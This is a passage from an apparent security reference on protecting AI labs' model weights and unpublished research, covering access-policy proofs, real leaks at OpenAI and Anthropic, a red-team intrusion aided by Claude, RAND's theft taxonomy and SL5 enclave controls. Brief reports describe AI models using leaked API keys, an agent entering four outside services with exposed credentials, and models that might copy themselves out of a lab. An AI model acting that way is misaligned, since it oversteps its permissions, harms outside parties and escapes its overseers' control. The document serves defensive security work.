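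A lab could leave less of this to judgement by having a program check the links in its code. Each link contains its expiry date and permissions, so the program can reject any link that lasts more than a week or allows changes to files. Nobody would then have to decide whether a link valid until 2051 was a false alarm. The program would miss links sent by email or chat, because it checks only the code it is given.

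### When an intruder uses an approved identity

Passwords and keys leak in many of the same ways as links. If a thief copies the credentials of the `serving` role, the authorization engine sees a request from `serving`. The lab has proved this:

```
reads(lab-weights) implies (p = "training" or p = "serving")
```

What it wants to know is this:

```
reads(lab-weights) implies the lab's own software sent the request
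```

The first statement implies the second only if nobody else has either role's credentials. A solver can't establish that from the policies, because they don't show whether anyone has copied a credential.

AI models, as well as people, can use leaked credentials to gain access. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that some of its models had used leaked keys. In a separate incident that July, an OpenAI agent used publicly exposed credentials to get into accounts on four outside services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

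A lab's keys can also leak from another company that holds them. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list several recent breaches. Railway and OpenCode lost their users' API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to a service. A breach at Fireworks, which runs AI models for other businesses, affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. The list doesn't describe what the attackers took from Fireworks, so it is unclear whether they stole keys.

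### Hacktron's entry into OpenAI

In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron got into OpenAI's private code using employees' accounts. OpenAI had authorised the testing through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find security flaws. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) describes the case in *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026).

The researchers began with OpenAI's public discussion forum. With help from Anthropic's model Claude, they exploited a flaw in the forum's software to get into its server, where they obtained tokens that showed who had signed in. Some belonged to OpenAI employees. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the sign-on system for employees' forum accounts also controlled their access to sensitive internal systems. A mistake in that system let the researchers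 use what they had found on the forum to take over ChatGPT accounts.

In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob say they compromised the accounts of "multiple" OpenAI employees on 25 July. Users can connect ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, to other services, and the researchers reached OpenAI's main internal code repository on GitHub through one employee's account. They went from finding the first flaw to reaching the code in less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026).

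Deutscher reports that sources told the *Wall Street Journal* the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". People familiar with OpenAI's systems said it did not contain model weights, according to 第一财经. Without the weights, a thief could not have run OpenAI's models, but a well-equipped rival might have learned how to improve its own.

To prove they had access, the researchers used the employee's Codex to propose a change to the code, and they say they did this without allowing themselves to learn anything sensitive. OpenAI's review found that they had read a limited amount of code and information about private repositories. The researchers, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), also said that the flaw could in theory have given access to employees' Slack messages and emails.

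If OpenAI had proved beforehand that only approved employees and their tools could read the repository, the proof would have remained true throughout, because the access to GitHub went through a tool that an employee had connected. Even a search for multi-step permissions would have missed this route unless it covered the forum, the sign-on system, ChatGPT and GitHub together, and someone checking who can read secret code might easily leave out a public help forum.

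Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, blames a failure of identity and the software supply chain more than the AI model. That seems right, because the forum software's flaw exposed the code only when combined with the sign-on system's mistake. OpenAI released a fix within 14 hours of the report, limited what the forum's login tokens could do and cancelled the affected ones. It paid Hacktron $6,500.

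The general rule behind that fix is that a service should accept only tokens meant for it:

```
accepts(service, token) implies the token names that service
```

A program could check this rule if the company wrote down which tokens each service accepts, as it does with storage policies. Someone could still steal a forum token, but it would give access only to the forum.

OpenAI then audited its systems more widely. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it had at one point assigned about a quarter of its production engineers to defence, and that they had found and fixed some serious problems.

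### Requiring more than an identity

A lab doesn't have to rely on identity alone. Its rules can also require the request to come from a known network, the person to use a device that the company manages, and the credentials to be recent. A solver can prove that the bucket's policies include the network requirement:

```
Y6 = reads(lab-weights) implies
     ((p = "training" or p = "serving")
      and vpcExists and vpc = "vpc-lab")
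```

A thief who copies the `serving` role's credentials then also needs access to the lab's network. The `IfExists` policy from earlier would fail this check because it accepts requests that lack the network field.

AWS issues only temporary credentials for roles, and each role has a setting that limits how long they last. A program can read that setting without a solver. If an engineer accidentally publishes temporary credentials, they soon stop working, while a permanent key works until somebody cancels it. The lab also has to make sure that nobody can use a permanent key to obtain new credentials for `training` or `serving`. Boundary Y3 helps by limiting who can take on those roles.

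The device requirement is harder to prove. An S3 request has no field that shows whether the sender's laptop is managed, so the lab has to check the laptop when the person signs in. The approvals program could run this check before it issues credentials but, as with the second person's approval, a policy proof can't show that it does.

Stronger sign-in helps against stolen passwords. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes an optional setting, released in April, that makes ChatGPT and Codex accounts harder to take over. But someone who steals a token after an employee has signed in may not need to sign in. To stop them, the service has to make the token expire quickly or check the device each time the token is used.

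The table shows how the three requirements would work against four kinds of intruder, assuming that the lab checks devices only at sign-in and that credentials last an hour:

| What the intruder does | Known network | Managed device | One-hour credentials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies a role's credentials and uses them at home | Blocks the request | No effect | Limit access to an hour |
| Signs in with an employee's password on another laptop | Blocks the request, unless the password also gives access to the network | Blocks the sign-in | No effect, because the intruder can sign in again |
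| Takes control of an employee's managed laptop | No effect if the laptop is on the network | No effect | No effect while the employee keeps signing in |
| Takes control of a serving machine | No effect | No effect | No effect, because AWS keeps renewing the machine's credentials |

A network requirement on OpenAI's code repository might not have stopped Hacktron's researchers. They worked through the employee's Codex, so a repository that accepted requests from Codex would probably have accepted theirs. A device requirement on the ChatGPT account could have stopped them, as long as ChatGPT checked the device whenever it received a token.

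### When the intruder is on an approved machine

Malware on an employee's computer can get around all three requirements by using the employee's own device, network and login. In May 2026, malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices through a wider attack on software packages that developers download. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*, the attackers reached a limited set of internal code repositories and stole a small number of credentials. OpenAI said it found no evidence that they had compromised customer data, production systems or its core intellectual property.

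A lab can protect weights from this better than it can protect its other files. Since nearly all legitimate readers of the weights are machines, the lab can keep ordinary laptops off `vpc-lab` and require the few approved people to work on a separate machine inside it. Besides the policy proof, the lab then needs a network proof, from a tool like Tiros, that no laptop can connect to `vpc-lab` directly. If both proofs hold, malware on a researcher's laptop can't read the weights itself, so the attacker has to get into a machine that can.

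Evaluation results and drafts are different because people need to open them on their own computers. An intruder who controls a researcher's laptop can read whatever the researcher can, including any copies already saved there.

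## Drafts, copies and research held outside the checked storage

Researchers save files on laptops, attach them to chat messages, send them to contractors and paste parts of them into AI tools. A checker examines only the stores that somebody has told it about, so a lab that has checked its buckets has proved this:

```
for every store S on the lab's list:
    reads(S) implies the reader is approved
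```

It wants to know this:

```
for every store S that holds a copy of the research:
    reads(S) implies the reader is approved
```

The second statement follows from the first only if every store that holds a copy is on the list. A solver can't establish that, because a bucket's policies contain no information about copies elsewhere. In March 2026, Anthropic exposed unpublished material twice within a week, and a check of its cloud storage policies would probably have caught neither mistake.

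### Anthropic's unpublished drafts

Nolan reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (26 March 2026) that strangers could read nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog without logging in. The files were in a content management system, the software a company uses to prepare and store its web pages. Everything staff uploaded was public unless someone marked it as private.

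Many of the files were old banners and logos. One file was a draft announcement that described Claude Mythos as the company's most capable model so far. Others gave details of a private retreat for European chief executives, and the title of one image mentioned an employee's parental leave.

Anthropic closed the system to the public after Fortune contacted it. The company blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" of an outside tool and said its own AI products were not involved. It described the material as early drafts that involved no core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. Nothing in Nolan's report contradicts this. But companies also keep research papers in such systems, and a stranger could have read an unpublished paper as easily as these drafts.

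iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened* gives a more technical explanation, part of which is the blogger's own inference. The addresses of images on Anthropic's website showed that the company used Sanity, a content system run by another firm. By default, Sanity lets anyone read a project's published content without logging in, so that a web page can fetch its text directly. Anthropic's website didn't need this, because the company's own server appeared to fetch the text and build the pages. The blogger had Claude send some requests to Sanity without a login, and they returned the website's content.

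The blogger guesses that somebody at Anthropic marked the draft as published in Sanity before the website had a page to display it. Visitors to the site would not have seen the draft, but anyone who queried Sanity could have read it. The draft dated from 13 March, so it may have been readable for almost two weeks.

Anthropic then deleted the draft, but Sanity keeps old versions of documents, for a year by default on large customers' projects. The blogger requested an earlier version and directly observed that the text was still readable. The blogger emailed Anthropic at 10 pm on 26 March and got a reply nine minutes later. By the next morning, Anthropic had blocked all reading without a login.

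### Rules that would have caught the mistakes

Anthropic could have caught the first fault with a short rule, in which `website-server` is the program that builds the pages:

```
reads(website-content) implies p = "website-server"
```

This violation is simple enough to find without a solver. A program could send Sanity one request without a login every hour and raise an alarm if the request succeeded. A refusal would be weaker evidence than a proof, since Sanity might still answer some other request, but the test would have found this mistake.

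The same rule covers the deleted draft if `reads` includes older versions, as it does in the invented lab's rules for its own buckets. An engineer can test this by publishing a harmless page, deleting it and requesting the old version without logging in.

A second rule limits what staff may put in the system:

```
(file is in website-content) implies (status = "released")
```

Under this rule, both faults would have exposed only material that Anthropic had already approved for release. The rule would create some extra work, because the web team would need a separate private place to prepare announcements.

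Zelkova could not have checked either of these rules, because it translates AWS policies and Sanity has its own settings. Access Analyzer also covers only AWS resources. The invented lab could prove its rule for `lab-drafts` every day while the website's copy of a draft was open to anyone.

### A public package with the wrong contents

On 31 March, five days after the report about the drafts, Anthropic confirmed that it had released internal source code for Claude Code, its coding tool. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) gives the total as around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic distributes the tool through NPM, a public service where developers download software packages. It appears to have uploaded the original code along with the finished version that computers run.

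The released code was for the harness, the software around the model that directs its use of other tools and sets limits on its behaviour. The release did not include any model's weights. Nolan thought this leak could be more damaging than the drafts, because a competitor could study the harness to improve its own product.

No access rule failed. Anthropic wanted everyone to be able to download the package, and everyone could. A proof that the package was public would have been correct and useless, because the mistake was in what the company put inside it. A rule that would have helped is:

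```
(file is in the package) implies (file is on the release list)
```

Before anyone uploads a new version, a program can unpack it and compare its file names with the list. The program also has to look inside the files, because an approved file can contain material that should stay private. In late 2025, according to Nolan, Apple left debugging files active in its redesigned App Store website, and anyone with a browser could read the site's code.

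Anthropic described the incident as "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, suggested that somebody had bypassed the normal safeguards, which Anthropic denied. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards failed to stop the package. An early version of Claude Code had also exposed its source code in February 2025, so a missing check seems at least as likely a cause as one employee's carelessness.

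### Why research spreads further than weights

A lab can keep its weights on servers and forbid copies on laptops, which RAND expects starting at the second of its five security levels for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it extremely difficult, and possibly infeasible, to isolate research ideas in the same way, since the ideas exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Some of the most valuable ideas are very short. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism used in modern language models could leak through an overheard phone call.

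RAND's list of 44 ways to steal such ideas includes exploiting wrong settings and finding extra copies with weaker protection. Those copies may be in researchers' notebooks, email attachments, chat logs, shared documents, abandoned code repositories, or drafts of talks and grant applications. The 20 experts RAND consulted thought even its weakest class of attacker could feasibly use several of the methods, including exploiting wrong settings and exposed credentials. That class is roughly one person with limited expertise, a few days and $1,000. These are judgements from a small group, but the case of Anthropic's drafts fits them well, since ordinary web requests were enough to read the drafts.

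Suppose a researcher at the invented lab writes up a new training method and saves it in `lab-drafts`. Within a month, there might be copies in five other places:

| Where the copy is | Does the proof about `lab-drafts` cover it? | What the lab can check instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A notebook on the researcher's laptop | no | Whether the laptop is encrypted and managed |
| A chat channel that includes contractors | no | Who belongs to the channel |
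| Slides that an outside tester has downloaded | no | Very little |
| A question to an outside AI service | no | The privacy settings, but not whether the service obeys them |
| A page in the website's content system | no | Whether a request without a login succeeds |

AI coding assistants can also spread research inside a company. An assistant that can read the whole codebase might suggest code from a project that its user isn't allowed to open. The access rules for that project would still be correct, because the assistant had permission to read it. A lab can reduce this risk by limiting the assistant to files that its user may read. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract source code and AWS keys from private repositories.

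RAND groups its recommended measures by the attacker they should stop. These are some that bear on scattered copies:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures | Effect on daily work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate efforts | Share sensitive research only with teams that need it; send none of it over insecure channels | Small |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disgruntled insiders | Label files by sensitivity; use software that stops sensitive files from leaving; ban personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
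| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Use only AI code assistants that run locally; make copies expire; review publications | Large |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the most sensitive work from all outside networks; allow no remote work on it | Severe |

The levels are cumulative, and RAND considers the fifth only plausibly sufficient. The experts largely agreed on the basic measures and on dividing research into compartments. They disagreed about whether the benefits of the strictest measures justify the loss in researchers' productivity. A lab needs the third level's labels before it can do much else, because software can't stop a sensitive file from leaving unless it is marked as sensitive.

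### What happens to text sent to AI services

A researcher who pastes unpublished work into an outside AI service gives a copy to the company that runs the model, and sometimes to several companies in between. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports an experiment by the security company Dragos on what happens to such text.

In *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, Constantin (2026) reports that Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained web links and credentials, including working AWS keys for empty accounts. Each link or credential appeared in only one prompt, so any attempt to use it showed that somebody had read that prompt.

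Attackers were stealing data from three companies that host models. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, which contained a couple hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours and used them to search for more credentials. According to the German blog post *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), some of the keys were in requests that the company had rejected before any model ran. The attackers were therefore copying text as it arrived.

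Many services offer zero data retention, a setting under which the company promises not to routinely store prompts after processing them. In two of the three breaches, attackers stole some requests that had this setting on, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Moore said the setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

Some prompts leaked without anyone breaking into a system. On one marketplace, which sends each request to the cheapest seller, sellers could read customers' prompts just by turning on logging. One Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention.

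An opened link is weaker evidence of theft than an attempt to use a planted key. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and automatically opened some of them. It said it had found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached outsiders. Dragos also recorded large US companies opening links after a request. The experiment could also have missed thefts, because it could detect a thief only if they used one of the planted secrets. Somebody who copied a description of a training method and only read it would have left no trace.

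OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to many model hosts, announced its response in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It dropped three hosts. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the entry points that hosts offer for particular models), in some cases as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

Dragos advises customers to choose the companies that run their models, avoid reseller marketplaces and check that privacy settings change where requests go. A frontier lab has a better option than most customers, because it can run its own models on its own machines and require staff to use them for unpublished work. Its contractors and outside testers may still use other services.

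### Listing the places that hold research

Before a lab can check these stores, it has to find them. It can keep an inventory that records what each store holds, who administers it and how the lab checks it. Staff will forget some stores, so a program should look for others. It can list every bucket in the lab's cloud accounts, and it can search sign-on records, bills and network logs for outside services that employees use. It can also examine the lab's public web pages for signs of other companies' systems, which is how the blogger at iter.ca identified Sanity. The result to act on is:

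```
unchecked = (stores the program found)
            minus (stores that some check covers)
```

Every store in `unchecked` needs either a check or a decision that it may hold only public material.

The program can find only stores that leave a trace in the lab's own records. A researcher who photographs a whiteboard with a personal phone leaves no such trace, nor does a contractor who forwards a document. Suppliers can also pass a lab's data to their own suppliers. After the Dragos report, OpenRouter began tracing network paths to find out whether the hosts it uses forward requests to others. OpenRouter's business is routing prompts, and it still has to investigate where they go, so a lab is unlikely to have a complete list of the companies that handle its prompts.

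### Checking settings and contents

The lab can test an outside service with a program that tries to open a private test file, first without logging in and then from an account that should have no access. This kind of test would have exposed the Sanity settings. If the service lets customers read their settings automatically, the program can also compare them with an approved list.

These tests take little effort, but each service needs its own. A test shows only how the service handles the lab's requests. It would not have revealed any of the three breaches Dragos found, because the intruders were inside the hosts' systems.

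Before anything goes to a public website, package or repository, a program can scan its content for secret keys, sensitivity labels and names of unreleased models. The lab could also put a unique marker phrase in every confidential document and block any release that contains it. But the marker disappears if somebody retypes a paragraph or takes a screenshot, and a new research idea in ordinary prose has no pattern for a program to recognise, so a person who knows the research still has to read papers and talks before they go out. RAND includes such reviews at its fourth level.

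### Planting decoys

A lab can use Dragos's method on its own files by planting fake credentials or documents with unique links among the real ones. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes thieves who took 53 planted AWS credentials over six days and tried each within ten seconds. But this method raises an alarm only after the theft, when the thief may already have the real files.

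The chance that a thief takes a decoy depends on how many files they copy. If a lab plants *d* decoys in a collection of *n* files, including the decoys, and a thief copies *k* of them at random, the chance of copying at least one decoy is roughly:

```
1 - (1 - d/n)^k
```

Decoys are better at revealing someone who copies a whole folder than someone who wants one paper. With 10 decoys among 1,000 files, a thief who copied 100 files would take at least one decoy about 63% of the time, while a thief who copied five would do so about 5% of the time. A stolen decoy alerts the lab only if the thief uses its credential or opens its link.

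RAND also recommends canary traps, in which a company plants false information. In the usual version, each recipient gets a slightly different document, so the company can trace a leaked copy to its recipient. This could help a lab that sends evaluation results to several outside testers, as long as the differences don't mislead them about the results.

### Keeping fewer copies

Reducing the number of copies helps even with stores that no inventory has found. As a rough illustration, suppose that each copy of a draft has an independent 1% chance of exposure in a year. The chance that at least one of *n* copies becomes exposed is:

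```
1 - 0.99^n
```

This is about 26% for 30 copies and about 5% for five. Real copies don't have equal or independent risks, since one intruder in a chat system could take hundreds at once, but each unnecessary copy still adds some risk.

The lab can begin by removing copies that nobody would miss, such as abandoned repositories, documents from finished contracts and old versions of deleted pages. It can also let testers work on a machine inside the lab, so they don't need to download the results. Removing more copies would make collaboration harder, because researchers make many copies to work together. Some leaks involve no stored copy. RAND cites a 2016 experiment across 46 companies in which testers tried to capture sensitive information just by looking around offices, and succeeded in 91% of attempts.

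## How much of the threat to model weights these checks cover

Model weights are easier to keep in one place than research ideas, so a proof about who can read the weights should be more useful than a similar proof for the ideas. But a thief can steal weights without requesting the file from the storage service. RAND (2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories, based on published cases and interviews with 32 experts. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real systems.

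### Sorting 38 ways to steal weights

RAND doesn't say which attacks a proof about access would stop, so this classification is this reference's own. It assumes a lab checks its policies, its internal readers and the multi-step routes to its weights. A check addresses an attack directly if it can find the weakness the attack exploits. It limits an attack in part if it can only reduce the number of people, accounts or suppliers worth attacking.

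| Category | Attacks | Addressed directly | Limited in part | Not touched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
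| Physical access | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **38** | **2** | **11** | **25** |

The checks directly address two attacks, exploiting wrong settings and expanding access that an intruder already has, but they cover neither completely. Among RAND's examples of wrong settings, a policy check would find the open S3 buckets but miss Microsoft's 38-terabyte link. A search for multi-step routes can find permissions that let an intruder move from one role to another, but it can't find a password in a computer's memory. Intruders used such passwords to gain further access in some of the cases, so a stricter reader might count the second attack as only partly limited.

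The eleven attacks that these checks partly limit mostly work by taking over someone or something that already has access. Three target credentials, by deceiving employees, guessing passwords or finding exposed keys, and another three use bribery, extortion or a spy who applies for a job. A proof can't stop an approved engineer from taking a bribe, but if only 20 of a lab's 3,000 employees can copy the weights, a spy has only 20 people worth approaching, and the lab can vet those 20 far more thoroughly than it could everyone.

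The other five are:

- stealing or tampering with an employee's device away from the office
- breaking into a supplier that has access
- tricking an AI model that can run code
- using a neglected way of signing in
- finding an extra copy of the weights

A policy proof can't find a forgotten copy, but it can show how few people were ever able to make one.

The remaining 25 attacks don't depend much on the lab's access rules. Someone who exploits a flaw in a serving machine's software gets whatever that machine can read, and a lab that offers a model to the public needs many such machines. Amazon's proof of its authorization engine makes mistakes in that program less likely, but the lab's encryption and sign-on systems can still have flaws. The physical attacks range from intruders posing as cleaners to a military takeover. In model distillation, the thief trains a new model on the answers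 that the original gives to ordinary customers, without ever accessing the weights.

Some of the 38 attacks are far more common than others, so access checks that cover two of them don't necessarily remove a twentieth of the danger. RAND cites a database of more than 20,000 US data breaches, in which over 11% involved an organisation disclosing information by accident. It also cites a Google finding that weak passwords accounted for nearly half of the security incidents in its cloud customers' accounts. These figures come from organisations of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to AI labs.

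The checks cover less of the danger from a capable state. RAND's experts judged that eight of the attacks were probably feasible only for state-level hackers. A state can also choose whichever route the lab has neglected, and extra protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another.

### What the security levels ask of access rules

RAND's five security levels for weights are cumulative, like its levels for research ideas. The table lists some of the measures that concern access to the weights:

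| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | Give access only to relevant groups of employees and log it |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Keep weights only on servers; track who can reach what and remove permissions nobody needs |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Let people use the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard; cap the number of people with access; give no outside service access |
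| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Store the weights on physically separate machines; limit outgoing data in hardware |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the weights completely, or keep them in hardware that can't output them; let nobody work alone |

Internal access findings provide much of the tracking that level 2 requires. At level 3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. A program could check these caps if the lab recorded who can use each role. Some of the experts said that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

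The invented lab's rules also fall short of Level 3. The lab's approvals program gives an engineer temporary credentials for `training`, so the engineer can read the files directly. RAND rules this out even for authorised users, because anyone who can read the weights can easily copy them. The engineer would instead have to use an interface that the security team has reviewed, or work on a machine with limited output or no outside connection.

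A policy proof can show who may use an interface to the weights, but not what they can extract through it, so somebody has to review the interface's code too. For example, an engineer could extract the whole model by repeatedly running a seemingly harmless program that returns one weight at a time.

The ready-made AWS checks become less useful from level 4 up. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide the required isolation, so a lab might have to run its own storage and build its own model of the access rules. At level 5, RAND asks for formal verification of critical hardware, which is a separate task from proving who can get access under a policy.

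### What the SL5 standard adds

In 2024, RAND considered security level 5 (SL5) unattainable for the time being. A non-profit task force wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is dated March 2026. The draft plans for attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people and up to $1 billion, who may spend years on one operation. It also considers AI models that might try to copy themselves out of a lab's systems, but contains no measures aimed only at them.

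Under the standard, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", isolated areas within a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network connection to another enclave. Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed can run inside, so a researcher can't open a session there and experiment freely. Labs must also require two people to approve critical operations on the weights.

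In an enclave, only a few programs should be able to read the weights, but it is harder to work out what those programs could send out. The standard warns of "composition attacks", in which an attacker leaks data by combining operations that the lab permits individually. An intruder can reach the weights through a chain of roles in a similar way, but the steps in a composition attack are computations on a chip, which no access policy describes. Proposed defences include making the chip accept tasks only in an approved order and running only larger, combined programs that the lab has verified not to leak data.

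The isolation would make some work much harder. Large amounts of data would have to travel between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The draft lists this as an open question and invites solutions.

### When an access rule fails

The standard also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave. This limit doesn't depend on who is asking. If a thief steals the right credentials or an engineer writes a faulty rule, the thief still has to get the whole model out through a narrow exit:

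```
copying time = size of the weights / outgoing data rate
```

The standard leaves each lab to set its own rate, but RAND suggests some figures. At level 3, a server on which researchers run their own code might return 400 kilobytes an hour. At level 4, the network connections together might carry no more than 5% of the weights' size in a year. At level 5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave an isolated network by any means, including disks and paper.

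The table applies each limit separately to the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example. It also shows the time for 200 gigabytes, because RAND advises labs to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the data or less. A model can still perform decently after its weights are shortened to 4 bits each, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 TB | Time to copy 200 GB | Most a thief gets in 24 hours |
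| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, on a connection of 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | under 3 minutes | the whole model |
| 50 GB a month | 3 years 4 months | 4 months | about 1.6 GB |
| 5% of the weights' size a year | 20 years | 2 years | about 0.27 GB |
| 400 KB an hour | about 570 years | about 57 years | 9.6 MB |

Even if Access Analyzer took the full 24 hours to detect a mistake, a thief facing the 5% limit would get only about 1/7,000 of the model in that time, and the lab would have time to fix the mistake.

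The bandwidth limit protects the weights only if they are stored inside the enclave. A slow connection on the lab's own network doesn't protect weights kept in S3, because a thief who exploits the `IfExists` mistake never enters that network.

Isolation alone isn't enough, because isolated networks sometimes have connections that nobody intended. One expert told RAND that this happened about 300 times a year on classified networks that run automated tests for it. A hardware limit on outgoing data at every physical exit would slow a thief who found such a connection.

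A bandwidth limit of 5 per cent of 2 terabytes a year would let the whole site send out about 3,200 bytes a second. That is around 800 tokens a second, if a token (the fragment of text that a model produces at each step) takes up about four bytes. This might be enough for a research team but is far too little for a popular chatbot. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests ways to send less, such as removing a model's reasoning from its answers. It is mainly meant for labs whose models do research internally, where the limit matters less.

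For public services, RAND recommends developing sealed devices that can run a model but can't output its weights. RAND knew of none in 2024. *AI Security Priorities* also proposes hardware-enforced protection for weights, including for national security settings where today's secure processors fall short.

The experts argued heatedly about bandwidth limits. Some called them very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed normal work. The arithmetic supports the first view for a closed research site and the second for a public service. The limits also do little to protect small files, because even at the 5% rate an attacker could copy out a gigabyte of evaluation results in less than four days.

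### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The reviews also identified potential exposure to "catastrophic misuse", according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026).

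Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for an exact level, but the estimate is plausible. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. The scale covers physical as well as digital theft, so a company could have faultless storage policies and still fall short of level 3.

Both companies have described measures like those in the higher levels. OpenAI said in June 2024 that several people had to approve access to its storage for research weights, and that its research systems could send data only to approved internet destinations. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to weights and had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Neither company mentioned formally verifying access rules in these announcements. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* credits senior security officers from both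 companies among its contributors, so both companies are at least involved in planning for stronger attackers.

### What the law asks

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but it doesn't set a security level. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A lab that discovered a theft before it had led to either might therefore have no duty to report it under that definition.

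New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary but more specific about weights. Companies that sign it state which attackers they intend to stop, keep a register of where unreleased weights are stored, and restrict and monitor access to them.

Neither California's law nor the EU code calls for a formal proof of who has access. A proof could still help a lab show that its published description is true, especially once outside auditors start asking for evidence.

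### An access report as audit evidence

At level 4, RAND tells labs to treat details of how they protect their weights as sensitive, which is a reason not to hand an auditor the full access configuration. A machine-checked report could reveal much less. To show that only `training` and `serving` can read its weights, the invented lab could give the auditor:

- the rule, in words and as a formula
- the checker's verdict, with its version and the time it ran
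- the number of people and programs that can use each role
- a cryptographic fingerprint of the access configuration

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the configuration files, and changing one character in them produces a different code. The fingerprint reveals no account or network names. If the auditor later asks to see the files, the lab can't substitute an edited version, because the fingerprint wouldn't match.

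The lab could still have run the checker on incomplete files. To prevent this, the auditor could watch the lab export its settings, then run the checker on the lab's computers and take away only the report. Cryptographic methods can, in principle, prove that a formula has no solution without revealing the formula. But the auditor would still need to know that the formula came from the lab's real settings, perhaps from the cloud provider's signature on the export.

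A single report covers only one moment. The lab could save a fingerprint of the files every day in a log that nobody can edit, and the auditor could choose past dates at random and ask to rerun the check on the files from those dates. This would make it risky for the lab to tighten its rules just before an audit and loosen them afterwards.

The auditor would still have to examine several things that the report takes for granted:

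- **The rule:** whether it covers older versions of files, permission changes and indirect routes, as well as ordinary reads.
- **The list of stores:** whether the lab has other copies of the weights, including backups and files left over from training.
- **The people:** whether the number who can use each role is accurate, and whether two approvals really come from two people.
- **The programs:** whether software that is allowed to read the weights could be made to output them.
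- **The exits:** whether data can leave by a route that nobody intended.

The last of these requires practical tests. At level 4, RAND asks labs to have software inside the protected store constantly try to reach the internet, and to have a team look for other ways out by hand. An auditor could similarly try to send out a harmless file the size of the model and measure how much of it gets through.

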